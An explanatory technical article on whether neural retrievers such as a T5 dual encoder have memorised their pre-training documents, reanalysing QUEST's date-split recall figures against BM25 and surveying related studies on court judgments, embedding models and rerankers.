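# Testing whether a retrieval model has memorised its pre-training documents, using document dates

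## The question and the terms it needs

A retriever ranks the documents in a collection by their relevance to a query. Search engines use retrievers, and so do chatbots that look up sources before they answer. Most neural retrievers begin as language models. Developers first train a network on a very large body of general text, called the pre-training corpus, and then adapt it to search.

Such a retriever may score higher on documents older than its pre-training corpus than on documents that appeared later. *QUEST* (Malaviya, Shaw and colleagues, 2023) reported a wide gap of this kind for Wikipedia articles. The gap has at least two possible explanations. The older articles may have been in the corpus, and the network may have retained something of them that helps at search time. Or the older articles may be easier to find for reasons unrelated to training; they might be longer, for instance,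 and so offer more text to match. BM25, a word-matching formula with no pre-training, also did worse on the newer articles in the QUEST test, so a gap by itself does not prove memorisation.

### Relevance labels and recall

Scoring a retriever requires a set of queries with relevance labels, which record which documents count as right answers to each query. QUEST has 3,357 queries, such as "1991 Novels set in Iceland", over a collection of 325,505 documents about films, books, plants and animals. Malaviya and colleagues built the queries from the names of Wikipedia categories and took the answers from the categories' members, with at most 20 per query. For films and books, they also paid annotators to grade each answer from 0 (definitely not relevant) to 3 (definitely relevant), based mostly on the document's text, and removed the answers that failed, about 24% of the query-document pairs.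 The grading takes judgement, and in a trial with three annotators per pair, all three agreed on whether the document was relevant only 61.4% of the time.

Recall@k is the share of a query's relevant documents that appear among the top k results. Suppose five articles in the collection answer the Iceland query and a retriever places three of them in its first 20 results. Recall@20 is then 3/5, or 0.6. If a fourth appears at rank 70, recall@100 is 0.8. Researchers average recall over all queries. A test by date computes it separately for older and newer documents. If four of the five articles predate the pre-training corpus and the three in the first 20 are all old, recall@20 is 0.75 for the older articles and 0 for the newer one. When each query has only one new article, its recall for new articles can only be 0 or 1, so the average needs many queries to be informative.

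Some retrieval papers report top-k accuracy instead. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) count a question as a success if any of the top k passages contains an answer. By that standard, the Iceland query is a success even though the new article is missing.

### BM25

BM25 scores a document by the query words it contains. Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT*, give a widely used form of the formula. For a query that uses each of its words once, it comes to

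$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_i \text{IDF}(q_i)\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,tf_i}{tf_i+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\dfrac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)},\qquad \text{IDF}(q_i)=\log\frac{N-n_i+0.5}{n_i+0.5}$$

where D is the document and the q_i are the words of the query Q.

Inverse document frequency (IDF) gives rare words more weight. N is the number of documents in the collection, and n_i is the number that contain the word. In a collection of QUEST's size, a word found in 100 documents has an IDF of about 8.1, and a word found in 100,000 has an IDF of about 0.8, using natural logarithms.

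The term frequency tf_i is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and k₁ controls how quickly the effect of repeats levels off. With k₁ at 0.9 and a document of average length, one occurrence multiplies the IDF by 1, two occurrences by 1.31 and ten by 1.74. The multiplier stays below 1.9 however often the word occurs.

The ratio |D|/avgdl is the document's length divided by the average length in the collection, and b sets how strongly length counts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (in full). At b = 0.4, a single occurrence of a term scores 1 in a document of average length, 0.84 in one twice as long, and 1.10 in one half as long. Without this adjustment, long documents would pick up more matches by accident because they contain more words of every kind. The adjustment may not offset that advantage exactly.

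Everything in the BM25 formula comes from the query and the collection being searched, except the parameters k₁ and b. Karpukhin and colleagues tuned these to 0.9 and 0.4, which are also the defaults in Pyserini, a common research toolkit for search. Two numbers cannot store a document, and BM25 scores an article written today with the same formula as one from 2005. If it does worse on newer articles, the cause lies in the articles, the queries or the labels. This makes BM25 a useful baseline for a test of memorisation.

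The name BM25 covers several formulas. When Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tried to reproduce the published BM25 scores on BRIGHT, a benchmark with long queries, they got different numbers and traced the difference to a variant that also applies the BM25 weighting to the query. The variant raised nDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality in the first ten results, from 4.3 to 7.9 on one of the coding sets and from 13.7 to 14.8 on average over all sets. Most of this difference comes from the long queries, so the variant probably matters less on QUEST, where queries average under nine words. A study that relies on a BM25 baseline should still state which variant it used.

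### The dual encoder

Word matching can miss a passage that answers a question in different words. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" A passage that answers this question calls Sauron a villain, but BM25 doesn't count "villain" as a match for "bad guy".

A dual encoder compares lists of numbers instead of words. One encoder turns the query into a vector, another turns the document into a vector of the same length, and the score is a measure of their similarity, in the simplest case the dot product:

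$$\text{sim}(q,d)=E_Q(q)^{\top}E_D(d)$$

A well-trained model gives "bad guy" and "villain" nearby vectors. A document's vector does not depend on the query, so the system can compute all the document vectors in advance. Karpukhin and colleagues did this for 21 million passages, with 768 numbers in each vector. For each search, the system then only has to encode the query and find the nearest document vectors.

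Luan, Eisenstein and colleagues (2020) point out in *Sparse, Dense, and Attentional Representations for Text Retrieval* that a BM25 score, like a dual encoder's, is a product of two vectors. BM25's vectors have one coordinate for every word in the vocabulary, filled in by a fixed rule, whereas a dual encoder computes its vectors with hundreds of millions of trained weights, which contain anything it has memorised. The paper also gives reasons to expect that a short fixed-size vector loses more detail from a long document than from a brief one, so document length may affect the two kinds of retriever differently.

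The QUEST retriever's weights come from two rounds of training. The retriever starts from T5, a language model that Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. T5's pre-training removes 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) from a text at random, and the network learns to output the missing tokens. For example, it might remove "for inviting" and "last" from "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week".

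The pre-training text came from C4, a cleaned-up collection of web pages based on an April 2019 release of the Common Crawl web archive. That month is C4's corpus date, and no document written later can be in it. An older document may also be missing from the training data, because C4's filters discard any page with fewer than five sentences, and the baseline model of Raffel and colleagues trained on only a fraction of what was left. A document's age is therefore an imperfect proxy for whether the model was trained on it.

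Fine-tuning then turns the language model into a retriever, using queries paired with relevant documents. Each training step takes a batch of B pairs. For every query, its own document is the right answer, and the other B − 1 documents in the batch serve as wrong answers, known as in-batch negatives. The loss for query i is

$$L_i=-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(q_i,d_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{\text{sim}(q_i,d_j)}}$$

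and it falls as the similarity of the right pair rises above that of the wrong ones. Malaviya and colleagues used batches of 512, which gives each query 511 wrong documents without any extra encoding. They followed Ni, Qu and colleagues (2021), who in *Large Dual Encoders Are Generalizable Retrievers* use a single T5 encoder for queries and documents alike, average its outputs into one vector, and take the cosine of the angle between two vectors as the similarity.

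Karpukhin and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 1,000 question–passage pairs was enough for their dual encoder to outperform BM25 on a set of real Google queries. So few pairs cannot have taught the network much about 21 million passages, so most of the knowledge it uses must come from pre-training. It remains unclear whether a general command of English is enough or the network also relies on memory of particular articles. The same question applies to current systems, because recent retrievers reuse generative language models as their encoders, according to *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026).

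### Memorisation as a difference between two models

In ordinary speech, to memorise a text is to be able to recite it. Research on machine learning has a causal definition that suits retrieval better. It goes back to Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), which deals with labelled examples: a learning algorithm has memorised a label if the trained model predicts it, and a model trained on the same data without that example probably would not. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, carried the idea over to text:

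$$\text{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]$$

Here x is a document, S a training set, A the training procedure and M a measure of performance on x. The formula is the average performance on x of models trained with x, minus the average for models trained without it. For a language model, M can be the share of tokens in x that it predicts correctly. For a retriever, M could be the share of queries relevant to x for which x ranks in the top k. S would then be the pre-training corpus, and the fine-tuning would be held fixed.

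The quantity after the minus sign is generalisation, the performance that would remain if the model had never trained on x, and it can be high. One news item in Zhang and colleagues' data, typed in capitals, had a memorisation score of 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted its tokens with an accuracy 65 percentage points higher than models that were not. A routine notice about stock options, one of many near-copies, scored 0.036. Wikipedia's formulaic entries on unincorporated communities in Virginia also scored low, presumably because a model trained on some of them can predict most of the next one.

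For a finished model, only half of the formula is available. Performance on a training document is there to measure, as Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) explain in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, but nobody can observe how the same model would have done without that document. Treating the missing half as zero confuses memorisation with how easy the text is to predict. Researchers can estimate it by training further models. A test by date takes a cheaper route and puts newer documents in its place. With P for average performance, the gap it measures splits into two parts:

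$$P_{\text{old, trained}}-P_{\text{new, untrained}}=\underbrace{P_{\text{old, trained}}-P_{\text{old, untrained}}}_{\text{memorisation}}+\underbrace{P_{\text{old, untrained}}-P_{\text{new, untrained}}}_{\text{confounds}}$$

A confound is any difference between older and newer documents, other than exposure, that changes retrieval scores. Suppose recall is 0.50 on older articles and 0.20 on newer ones, and the retriever would have reached 0.42 on the older ones without training on them. Memorisation then accounts for 0.08 of the 0.30 gap, and confounds account for the remaining 0.22. In practice the 0.42 is unknown, so the effect of the confounds has to be estimated. BM25's recall gap between older and newer articles can serve as an estimate, but it is accurate only to the extent that the confounds affect both systems equally.

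Retrieval is more complicated than language modelling here because documents compete for the k places. If memorisation moves thousands of older articles up the list, they push newer ones down, and both shifts widen the gap between the two groups.

### Wording, facts and category links

A retriever might have memorised different things about an article. One is its wording, meaning that the network can restore the article's sentences when some words are missing. This is probably of modest use in search, because queries seldom repeat an article's sentences and the encoder receives the full text, or at least its opening, when it computes the document's vector.

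Facts about the subject are more useful. The network may have stored that a certain novel takes place in Iceland, whether or not the article mentions it. Malaviya and colleagues found that about 30% of the answers they checked had only partial evidence in the document, so confirming the match could require background knowledge. An encoder that supplies the missing fact could place the document closer to the query. But reviews and news reports may also mention the setting, in which case removing the article from the corpus would change little, and the article would rightly count as barely memorised under the counterfactual definition. Dates are also a poor guide to whether a fact was in the corpus. A Wikipedia article from 2021 may describe a plant that botanists named two centuries ago, so a 2019 corpus could contain the article's facts but not its wording.

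In *Dense Passage Retrieval*, Reichman and Heck (2024) probed and edited networks trained by the DPR method (that of Karpukhin and colleagues) and concluded that the pre-trained model's knowledge limits what the retriever can retrieve. *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning* (2025), a reproducibility study of their work, likewise found that DPR models rely on pre-trained knowledge and that fine-tuning mainly changes activation patterns in the network. The claim of a strict limit seems too strong, since the encoder can use a new document's own text, and the QUEST dual encoder retrieved some articles newer than its pre-training corpus. A weaker claim, that retrieval is worse on subjects absent from pre-training, is plausible.

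The last thing the model could have memorised is the link between a kind of query and a document. For Wikipedia, this means category membership, such as an article's place under "Novels set in Iceland". In QUEST, these links nearly give the answers, because the queries derive from category names. Malaviya and colleagues therefore left the category labels out of the documents, and used document dates to test whether T5 had memorised parts of the category graph.

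Plain text can supply wording and facts, but not the link in the form that retrieval needs, because blank-filling involves no queries or relevance labels. Category names are unlikely to have entered the corpus as ordinary text. Wikipedia prints them at the foot of each article, but C4's cleaning rules keep only lines that end in a full stop, an exclamation mark, a question mark or a closing quotation mark, and a row of category names normally ends in none of these. A sentence in the article that gives the novel's year and setting would be kept. If T5 does encode category membership, it most likely learned it from facts stated in prose, which fine-tuning taught the retriever to use.

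A retriever learns the links by training on pairs. Malaviya and colleagues added 5,000 category-based queries, with their matching articles, to the fine-tuning data. Ni and colleagues added a training stage before fine-tuning, with about 2 billion question–answer pairs and similar exchanges from web forums. The QUEST retriever was trained without that stage, starting from a plain T5 checkpoint. In a retriever that did go through it, an advantage for older documents might come from memorised pairs as well as from memorised text, and a comparison by date would not separate the two.

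### What a benchmark score predicts

People run retrievers on collections that keep growing, but choose a retriever by its benchmark scores on documents that are often years old. In the example above, 0.08 of the 0.50 recall on older articles would not carry over to new ones, so recall on new articles of the same length and kind would be 0.42. A benchmark made up wholly of old documents would not show this drop, and it would favour the dual encoder in any comparison with BM25, which has no such advantage on old documents. If length explained the entire gap, recall would still be 0.50 on new articles of the same length as the old ones.

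## The QUEST test of a T5 dual encoder against BM25

The idea of comparing older and newer documents, with BM25 as the baseline, comes from an appendix to the QUEST paper. T5 was pre-trained on C4, which includes Wikipedia, so Malaviya and colleagues checked whether it had memorised parts of the category graph. They split the articles by creation date and measured recall for each group. The appendix is one paragraph and a table with four recall figures.

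### How QUEST pairs queries with articles

Malaviya and colleagues built the queries from category names in a 2022 copy of Wikipedia, counting members of subcategories as members of the parent category. They used seven templates, which combine up to three categories with "and", "or" and "not". The simplest template uses a single category ("2004 German novels"). Another subtracts a third category from the overlap of two ("Orchids of Indonesia and Malaysia but not Thailand"). Every query needed at least two answers. For an overlap of two categories, each category also needed more than 50 members, so that neither alone would come close to giving the answer.

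The process produced 4,200 queries in stilted English. One worker rewrote each query, and three others checked that the new version was fluent, natural and true to the original. About 11% failed this check. The final set has 1,307 queries for training, 323 for validation (choosing settings) and 1,727 for testing. Each query has 10.5 correct answers on average.

*Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (Scales, Schärli and Bousquet, 2025) gives the example query "Action comedy films from Taiwan or comedy films about martial arts from China". The answers are *The Adventures of Jinbao*, *The Invincible Constable* and *The Village of No Return*. A retriever has to rank these three articles among the top 100 of 325,505.

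### The two retrievers and the date split

The dual encoder started from T5-Large (version 1.1). Fine-tuning processed about 7.7 million pairs (15,000 steps of 512), all drawn from 6,307 queries, of which 1,307 were training queries and 5,000 were synthetic. The encoder reads only the first 512 tokens of an article, which is usually enough. When Malaviya and colleagues examined a sample of errors by hand, 93.2% of the articles that contained sufficient evidence had it within those tokens.

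The fine-tuning pairs came from the same copy of Wikipedia as the test queries, so they could include articles written after T5's pre-training. The date split therefore separates articles only by whether they could have been in the pre-training data. Fine-tuning could still bias the comparison, because older articles have had more time to collect categories. If they appeared in more fine-tuning pairs as a result, the dual encoder would improve on older articles and BM25 would not. The paper does not report the number of fine-tuning pairs by article age.

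The appendix also refers to T5's pre-training date without stating it. T5 was trained after April 2019, the date of the C4 corpus. If the test used the training date as its cutoff, an article written between the two dates would count as old even though C4 could not have contained it.

### The result and the authors' reading

Average recall@100 came out as follows.

| Retriever | Articles created before pre-training | Articles added after pre-training |
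|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.183 | 0.050 |
| T5-Large dual encoder | 0.466 | 0.171 |

Both systems did much worse on the newer articles. Malaviya and colleagues note that the ratio between the scores on older and newer articles is similar for both systems, and conclude that factors other than memorisation may explain the difference. They give length as an example, since the older articles averaged 759.7 words and the newer ones 441.2. They do not claim that T5 memorised nothing, or estimate how much of the gap memorisation could account for.

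BM25's scores fell steeply on the newer articles, as the dual encoder's did, so either those articles are harder to find or something in the scoring makes them look harder. The dual encoder's fall is therefore weaker evidence of memorisation than it would seem without the BM25 row.

The length figures probably describe only the articles that answer some query. Over the whole collection, the average article has 452.2 words. If the two groups made up the whole collection and the authors counted words in the same way both times, the share of older articles would be

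$$\frac{452.2-441.2}{759.7-441.2}\approx 0.035$$

Only 3.5% of the articles would then predate T5, which is not believable for an encyclopedia that was 18 years old in April 2019. Answers to QUEST queries may well be longer than the average article, because many must belong to two or three chosen categories at once, and long articles on well-known subjects tend to have more categories. The paper names length as a possible cause but does not test it. Comparing older and newer articles of the same length would have shown how much of each system's gap remained.

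### Three ways to compare the falls

"Similar" overstates how close the ratios are. The dual encoder's recall on older articles is 2.7 times its recall on newer ones, and BM25's is 3.7 times. Memorisation should make the dual encoder's recall fall further than BM25's, but by this measure it fell less.

Other measures give different answers. The calculations below are not in the paper, but they use only its four recall figures. Odds are the chance of a hit divided by the chance of a miss, so a recall of 0.466 corresponds to odds of 0.466/0.534, or 0.87. The last column gives the recall that the dual encoder would have had on newer articles if its recall had fallen exactly as BM25's did. Its actual recall on those articles was 0.171.

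| Measure of the fall | BM25 | Dual encoder | Dual encoder's expected recall on newer articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points (older minus newer) | 0.133 | 0.295 | 0.333 |
| Ratio (older divided by newer) | 3.7 | 2.7 | 0.127 |
| Odds ratio (older odds divided by newer odds) | 4.26 | 4.23 | 0.170 |

In absolute points, the dual encoder's score fell by 0.162 more than BM25's. This difference-in-differences, if taken at face value, would mean that more than half of the dual encoder's gap came from memorisation. As a ratio, the dual encoder's score on new articles was higher than BM25's fall would predict, which gives no sign of memorisation. In odds, the two systems fell by the same amount.

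None of the three measures is clearly the right one. Comparing drops in points is unfair to the dual encoder, because BM25 started at 0.183 and could not have lost 0.295. Ratios give different results for hits and misses. The dual encoder fell less by the ratio of hits, but its miss rate rose by a factor of 1.55, from 0.534 to 0.829, while BM25's rose by a factor of 1.16, from 0.817 to 0.950. Odds ratios give the same comparison for hits and misses, but a shorter article need not cut every retriever's odds by the same factor. The close match between 4.26 and 4.23 is also partly luck, because BM25's 0.050 is rounded and its true factor could be anything from about 4.2 to 4.3.

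Choosing a scale means assuming something about how length and other confounds affect the two systems, and that assumption cannot be tested with four numbers. A better comparison would start both systems from the same recall on older articles. Whichever then had the lower recall on newer articles would have fallen further by all these measures. Giving BM25 a longer list of results could bring the two level. On the full test set, BM25 reaches a recall of 0.395 in its first 1,000 results, close to the dual encoder's 0.386 in its first 50. Malaviya and colleagues report the date split only at 100 results, where the two systems are far apart.

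They also report it for only one size of T5. The smaller T5-Base dual encoder had an overall recall@100 of 0.455, against 0.476 for T5-Large. A larger network can memorise more, so if the gap had been wider for T5-Large than for T5-Base, with the same documents and fine-tuning, that would have been some evidence of memorisation.

### Overall recall is higher than recall on either group

The paper's main results give a recall@100 of 0.197 for BM25 and 0.476 for the T5-Large dual encoder. Each figure is higher than both of that system's figures in the date split. This is odd because, for any single query, overall recall is a weighted average of recall on the older and newer answers, so it has to lie between the two.

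An average over many queries can break this rule. Suppose one query has nine older answers, all found, and one newer answer, missed, while a second query has the reverse. Overall recall is 0.9 for both queries, yet average recall is 0.5 on the older answers and 0.5 on the newer ones. Something similar could have happened in QUEST only if the retrievers did well on whichever age group supplied most of a query's answers. BM25's recall on newer articles was just 0.050, which limits how often this could have happened. Even with the most favourable arrangement of hits, BM25's overall score could reach 0.197 only if more than a quarter of the queries had answers from both periods.

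Degenhart, Timman and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval*, reran BM25 on the 1,727 test queries and got the same overall recall to three decimals, 0.104 in the first 20 results and 0.197 in the first 100. They did not split the articles by date. Since the overall figures match, any discrepancy lies in how Malaviya and colleagues computed the figures in the appendix.

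QUEST may have used other queries for the date split. The appendix does not name the set, but the error analysis used the 323 validation queries, so the date split may have used them too. Or QUEST may have left out articles for which no creation date was found. The remaining possibility concerns queries that have no answers in one of the two groups. It would matter more because it could create much of the gap by itself.

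### Queries with no newer answers

If Wikipedia had all three articles for the query about Taiwanese and Chinese comedies before T5's pre-training, recall on newer articles for that query is zero out of zero, which is undefined. For this test, it makes sense to leave the query out of the average for newer articles, because counting it as 0 would treat the retriever as if it had missed an article that does not exist.

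This mistake is easy to make because some software does it by default. PyTorch's *Source code for torcheval.metrics.ranking.retrieval_recall*, part of a library for scoring models, sets recall to 0 when a query has no relevant document, unless the user chooses to skip such queries, count them as 1, or stop with an error. Malaviya and colleagues do not say which rule they followed, and there is no evidence that they used this library.

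Overall recall is higher than both subset figures, which would be explained if queries with no answers in a subset were counted as 0 for that subset. For example, the answers to the QUEST query "2020's drama films shot in cleveland" may all be articles written after April 2019. If so, and the retriever found every film, the query would count as 1 in the overall average but 0 in the average for older articles.

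The effect on newer articles would be much larger, since many queries probably have no newer answers. Let s be the share of queries that have at least one. Then

$$\text{reported recall on newer articles}=s\times\text{actual recall on newer articles}$$

where the actual recall is the average over the queries that do have a newer answer. The factor s is the same for every retriever. If newer articles were exactly as easy to find as older ones and s were 0.3, every system's reported recall would still fall by 70%. Similar ratios for BM25 and the dual encoder, which the authors took as a sign that something other than memorisation was at work, are what this scoring rule would produce with no real gap at all.

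It probably does not account for everything. If there were no real gap, s would be 0.27 from BM25's figures and 0.37 from the dual encoder's, although a small sample could produce a difference that large. Newer articles are also shorter, which presumably has some effect.

The scoring rule would also change the comparison between the systems. Suppose 5% of the right answers are newer articles, scattered at random over the queries. With 10.5 answers per query, at most about 42% of queries would have a newer answer, and fewer if newer articles cluster in queries about recent films. Take s as 0.4, and assume that nearly every query has at least one older answer, so the figures for older articles don't change. Actual recall on newer articles would be 0.125 for BM25 and 0.43 for the dual encoder. BM25 would have lost about 0.06 and the dual encoder about 0.04, so the dual encoder would no longer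 have the larger loss. The two losses would be equal at an s of about 0.43. A comparison by odds would also favour the dual encoder. Only the comparison by ratio is the same under either scoring rule, because s multiplies both systems' figures and cancels.

All of this depends on a scoring rule that the authors may not have used. The obvious place to look for the rule is the project's code repository. The released data can't settle the question because, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for QUEST*, each document has only a title and a text, with no creation date. But Wikipedia keeps a public history of every article, so a researcher could look up when each one first appeared. Since BM25's overall score is exactly reproducible, the researcher could then run BM25 on the test and validation queries under each scoring rule and see which combination of query set and rule gives 0.183 and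 0.050. That would probably identify the rule the authors used, without retraining T5.

### Sample size and label errors

The appendix does not report the number of newer articles or any confidence intervals. These omissions matter most for BM25's recall of 0.050, which rests on very few hits. If 200 queries had one newer answer each, for example, BM25 would have found ten of those 200 answers. The 95% interval for its recall would be about 0.02 to 0.08, and its ratio of older to newer recall could be anywhere from 2.3 to 9. The dual encoder's interval would be 0.12 to 0.22, for a ratio of 2.1 to 3.9. Because these ratio ranges overlap, they would not show which system's recall had fallen by the larger factor. Comparing the systems query by query would narrow the uncertainty, since both answer the same queries, but the paper does not include per-query results.

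Errors in the labels add to the uncertainty. For 100 QUEST questions, using a reduced collection of 328 articles, Scales and colleagues checked by hand every listed answer and every answer proposed by the systems they tested. They checked each one against the article and outside sources such as IMDb. Some listed answers were wrong or debatable, and some correct ones were missing. In an earlier study, a language model that answers from retrieved documents gave a complete set of answers to 35% of the questions. When Scales and colleagues ran the same approach with corrected labels, it gave a complete set for 55%. They estimate that at least a third of the apparent errors in the earlier study were faults in the labels or debatable cases.

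A wrong answer on the list lowers recall, because a good retriever will not find it. Such mistakes would explain little of the gap if they were equally common among older and newer articles, but they are more common in some subjects than in others. Malaviya and colleagues looked at answers that their best system had missed and judged 91.1% of them relevant for films and books, but only 81.4% for plants and animals, where no annotators had filtered the labels. Articles on plants and animals are also much shorter, averaging 258 and 293 words, against 532 for films and 655 for books. If the newer group contained more plants and animals than the older group, that difference alone would give it shorter articles and worse labels. A breakdown of the two groups by subject would show whether this happened, but the appendix does not include one.

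### A test with invented people

Degenhart and colleagues also studied the role of background knowledge, but used documents about invented people rather than newer articles. Their benchmark, LIMIT+, has 50,000 of these people, each with a list of things they like, and queries such as "Who likes Thin Mints but not the Los Angeles Rams?" A model cannot learn what an invented person likes from general text about the world.

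Of the three systems, BM25 had the lowest recall@100 on QUEST and the highest on LIMIT+. It scored 0.197 on QUEST and 0.837 on LIMIT+. GritLM-7B, a dual encoder with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.419 and 0.094, and Qwen3-Embedding, with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.384 and 0.045.

The dual encoders' collapse on LIMIT+ seems better explained by their use of a single vector per document than by missing knowledge, so it does not prove that they relied on memorised facts in QUEST. GTE-ModernColBERT, another pre-trained neural retriever, could not have memorised anything about the invented people either, yet it scored 0.294 on QUEST and 0.733 on LIMIT+. Unlike the dual encoders, it keeps a separate vector for every token, so a long list of unrelated likes does not have to fit into one vector. LIMIT+ also rewards exact word matching, which is what BM25 does. Moving from QUEST to LIMIT+ changes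 the kind of document and the kind of query as well as the opportunity to memorise, whereas the date split at least stays within Wikipedia.

The T5 dual encoder's large lead over BM25 on QUEST is not in itself a sign that T5 had memorised Wikipedia during pre-training, because fine-tuning on category queries can evidently add a good deal to a QUEST score. The T5 dual encoder's recall@100 of 0.476 is higher than that of every retriever in the comparison by Degenhart and colleagues, including models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but only one of those retrievers, LogiCol, had been trained on QUEST. LogiCol began as E5-base-V2, a small general-purpose retriever that scored 0.318 on QUEST. Training on an enlarged version of QUEST raised its score to 0.419, while its recall on LIMIT+ fell from 0.032 to 0.017.

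## Other retrieval studies that compare seen and unseen material

Researchers have run several comparisons like the QUEST test, mostly for other purposes. These comparisons differ in what the model may have seen (documents, citation links or image captions) and in whether it would have seen them during pre-training or fine-tuning. Some use BM25 as the control, while others add a second neural model whose training data end at a different date, which can control for confounds that BM25 does not.

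### Court judgments and exposure during fine-tuning

*ECtHR-PCR* (Santosh, Haddad and Grabmair, 2024) tests how well retrieval models find earlier judgments that could support a lawyer's argument. It uses 15,729 English-language judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Each query is the facts section of a judgment, and the correct results are the earlier judgments that the court cited, 12 per test query on average. The queries are split by date, with training queries from 1960 to 2014, validation queries from 2015 to 2017, and 3,231 test queries from 2018 to 2022.

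Over the whole test period, BM25 had a recall@1000 of 0.604. A dual encoder with separate networks for queries and documents reached 0.673, and one with a single shared network reached 0.589. Santosh and colleagues also plotted recall@1000 for each test year and found that both dual encoders declined faster than BM25. They attribute this to unseen documents, because most citations in 2018–2020 were to judgments the encoders had seen in training, while later citations were more often to judgments they had not seen.

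Memorisation predicts a steeper fall for the neural systems, but the exposure here is to fine-tuning data. If many training queries cite a judgment, it is repeatedly the right answer, and the encoder may learn to rank it highly for almost any case. The encoder could not have learned this about a judgment from 2019. This would be memorisation of which precedents are popular, and it could arise even if pre-training had left no trace of any judgment.

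Santosh and colleagues built their encoders on LegalBERT, a 2020 language model for legal text, freezing its weights and training only the layers on top. LegalBERT's pre-training data cannot include judgments from 2021 or 2022, but it could include those from 2015 to 2019, which were not in the fine-tuning data. Reporting recall by the date of the cited judgment could therefore help separate exposure in pre-training from exposure in fine-tuning, but the paper groups results by query date, so each year's figure mixes old and new judgments.

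The collection also grew during the test period. Each query is run only against earlier judgments, and their number rose from about 12,000 to about 15,700, so a list of 1,000 results covered roughly 8% of the collection at the start and 6.4% at the end. This makes the task harder for every system and presumably explains part of BM25's decline. But it may not affect both systems equally, because the added judgments may resemble a query more closely in meaning than in wording, or the reverse. The study is therefore good evidence that the performance of these dual encoders declines faster over time than BM25's, but weak evidence about the cause.

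### Embedding models on newer documents

Two studies from 2026 test embedding models, which are dual encoders released for general use, on recent text. *RATIO* (Sharon and Hope, 2026) uses sentences from computer science papers. Each query is one sentence, and the right answer is the sentence that followed it in the paper. The test only uses pairs where a phrase such as "To address this issue" marks the connection. All test papers date from January to May 2026, after the release of every model in the comparison.

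Scores were substantially higher in pilot experiments with splits that ignored dates. Sharon and Hope consider this consistent with the models having seen the test texts in pre-training. They report no figures or BM25 scores for the pilots, so it remains possible that the older sentences were simply easier to match. If BM25 also scored higher in the pilots, memorisation would not be needed to explain the difference.

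The results on the 2026 papers are more informative, because none of the models can have memorised those documents. The scores are MRR@10, which gives a query 1 point if the right answer comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on down to 1/10, and averages over queries. Without any fine-tuning on the task, the best neural retriever beat BM25 on all three types of query, by 29.6 to 17.6, 12.1 to 8.3, and 18.6 to 10.9 (out of 100). A neural retriever can therefore beat BM25 without memorisation, but we can't tell from these results how much of the lead on older benchmarks comes from memorisation.

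In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) come closer to a comparison by document date. They ran the same 203 queries on October 2024 and October 2025 copies of ten code repositories. The queries are questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow about LangChain, a library for building applications on language models. BM25's recall@50 fell from 0.170 to 0.154. Of the 13 embedding models, seven improved slightly, one stayed level and five declined, none by more than 0.008.

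This is the opposite of what memorisation would produce, but it is not strong evidence against memorisation. The later copy is a revised collection, and many of its files were probably in the earlier copy too. Some of the models came out in 2025 or later and may have been trained on the revised files. The relevance labels are also a weak point, because they came from a language model that judged only documents found by BM25 or one of three embedding models.

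Between the two dates, LangChain's developers reorganised their documentation, and the share of relevant documents that came from its main repository dropped from 50.9% to 24.8%. Many of the answers were now in the repositories of related projects such as LlamaIndex, which may describe the same functions in different words. That would hurt BM25, which matches words, more than an embedding model. BM25's scores can therefore fall for reasons that barely affect a neural retriever, and in a test by date such a fall could hide memorisation.

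Other work already compares systems with BM25 as a collection changes. LongEval is a shared evaluation in which research teams run their systems on successive versions of a collection, and *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (2025) reports changes in effectiveness relative to BM25. *Evaluating Temporal Persistence Using Replicability Measures* (2023) also used BM25 as the reference, on an earlier LongEval dataset. One of its measures, the effect ratio, divides a system's lead over BM25 on the later version by its lead on the earlier one, so a value of 1 means the lead has not changed.

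Points and ratios again conflict on the QUEST figures. The effect ratio would be 0.43, but the dual encoder's relative improvement (its lead as a percentage of BM25's recall) rose from 155% to 242%. LongEval's measures also sometimes differed on which systems had held up best. LongEval tests whether a system stays effective as its collection changes, and a system could fail that test without having memorised anything.

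### Rerankers on queries newer than the model

A reranker improves the order of a retriever's first results, usually by processing the query and the documents together. If it has memorised a benchmark's questions or passages, its scores on that benchmark will be too high. Researchers have built two test sets to avoid this problem.

*Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) introduced NovelEval, a set of 21 questions about events after the release of GPT-4, such as which film won the 2023 Palme d'Or. Each question comes with 20 passages from a Google search, which annotators graded by hand. The researchers also asked GPT-4 the questions to make sure it did not know the answers. On a scale of 0 to 100, nDCG@10 was 55.77 for BM25, 84.62 for monoT5-3B (a reranker built on T5) and 90.45 for GPT-4.

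GPT-4's lead over monoT5-3B was larger on new questions than on older benchmarks, although it should have been smaller if it came from GPT-4 having seen those benchmarks. GPT-4 led by 5.8 points on NovelEval, the set of new questions, compared with 3.8 and 1.7 points on web-search queries from the 2019 and 2020 TREC evaluations, and an average of 2.3 points over eight sets from BEIR, a collection of varied search tasks. The comparison is loose because NovelEval has few questions and models rank only 20 Google results for each, while on the older sets they rank BM25's top 100. But GPT-4 could evidently rank passages it had never seen.

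A test set like NovelEval can be assumed unseen only for a short time. *RankZephyr* (2023) reused the same questions a few months later to test a new reranker, but any model trained on web text from after June 2023 may have had the passages in its training data. The NovelEval paper recommended continual updates for this reason.

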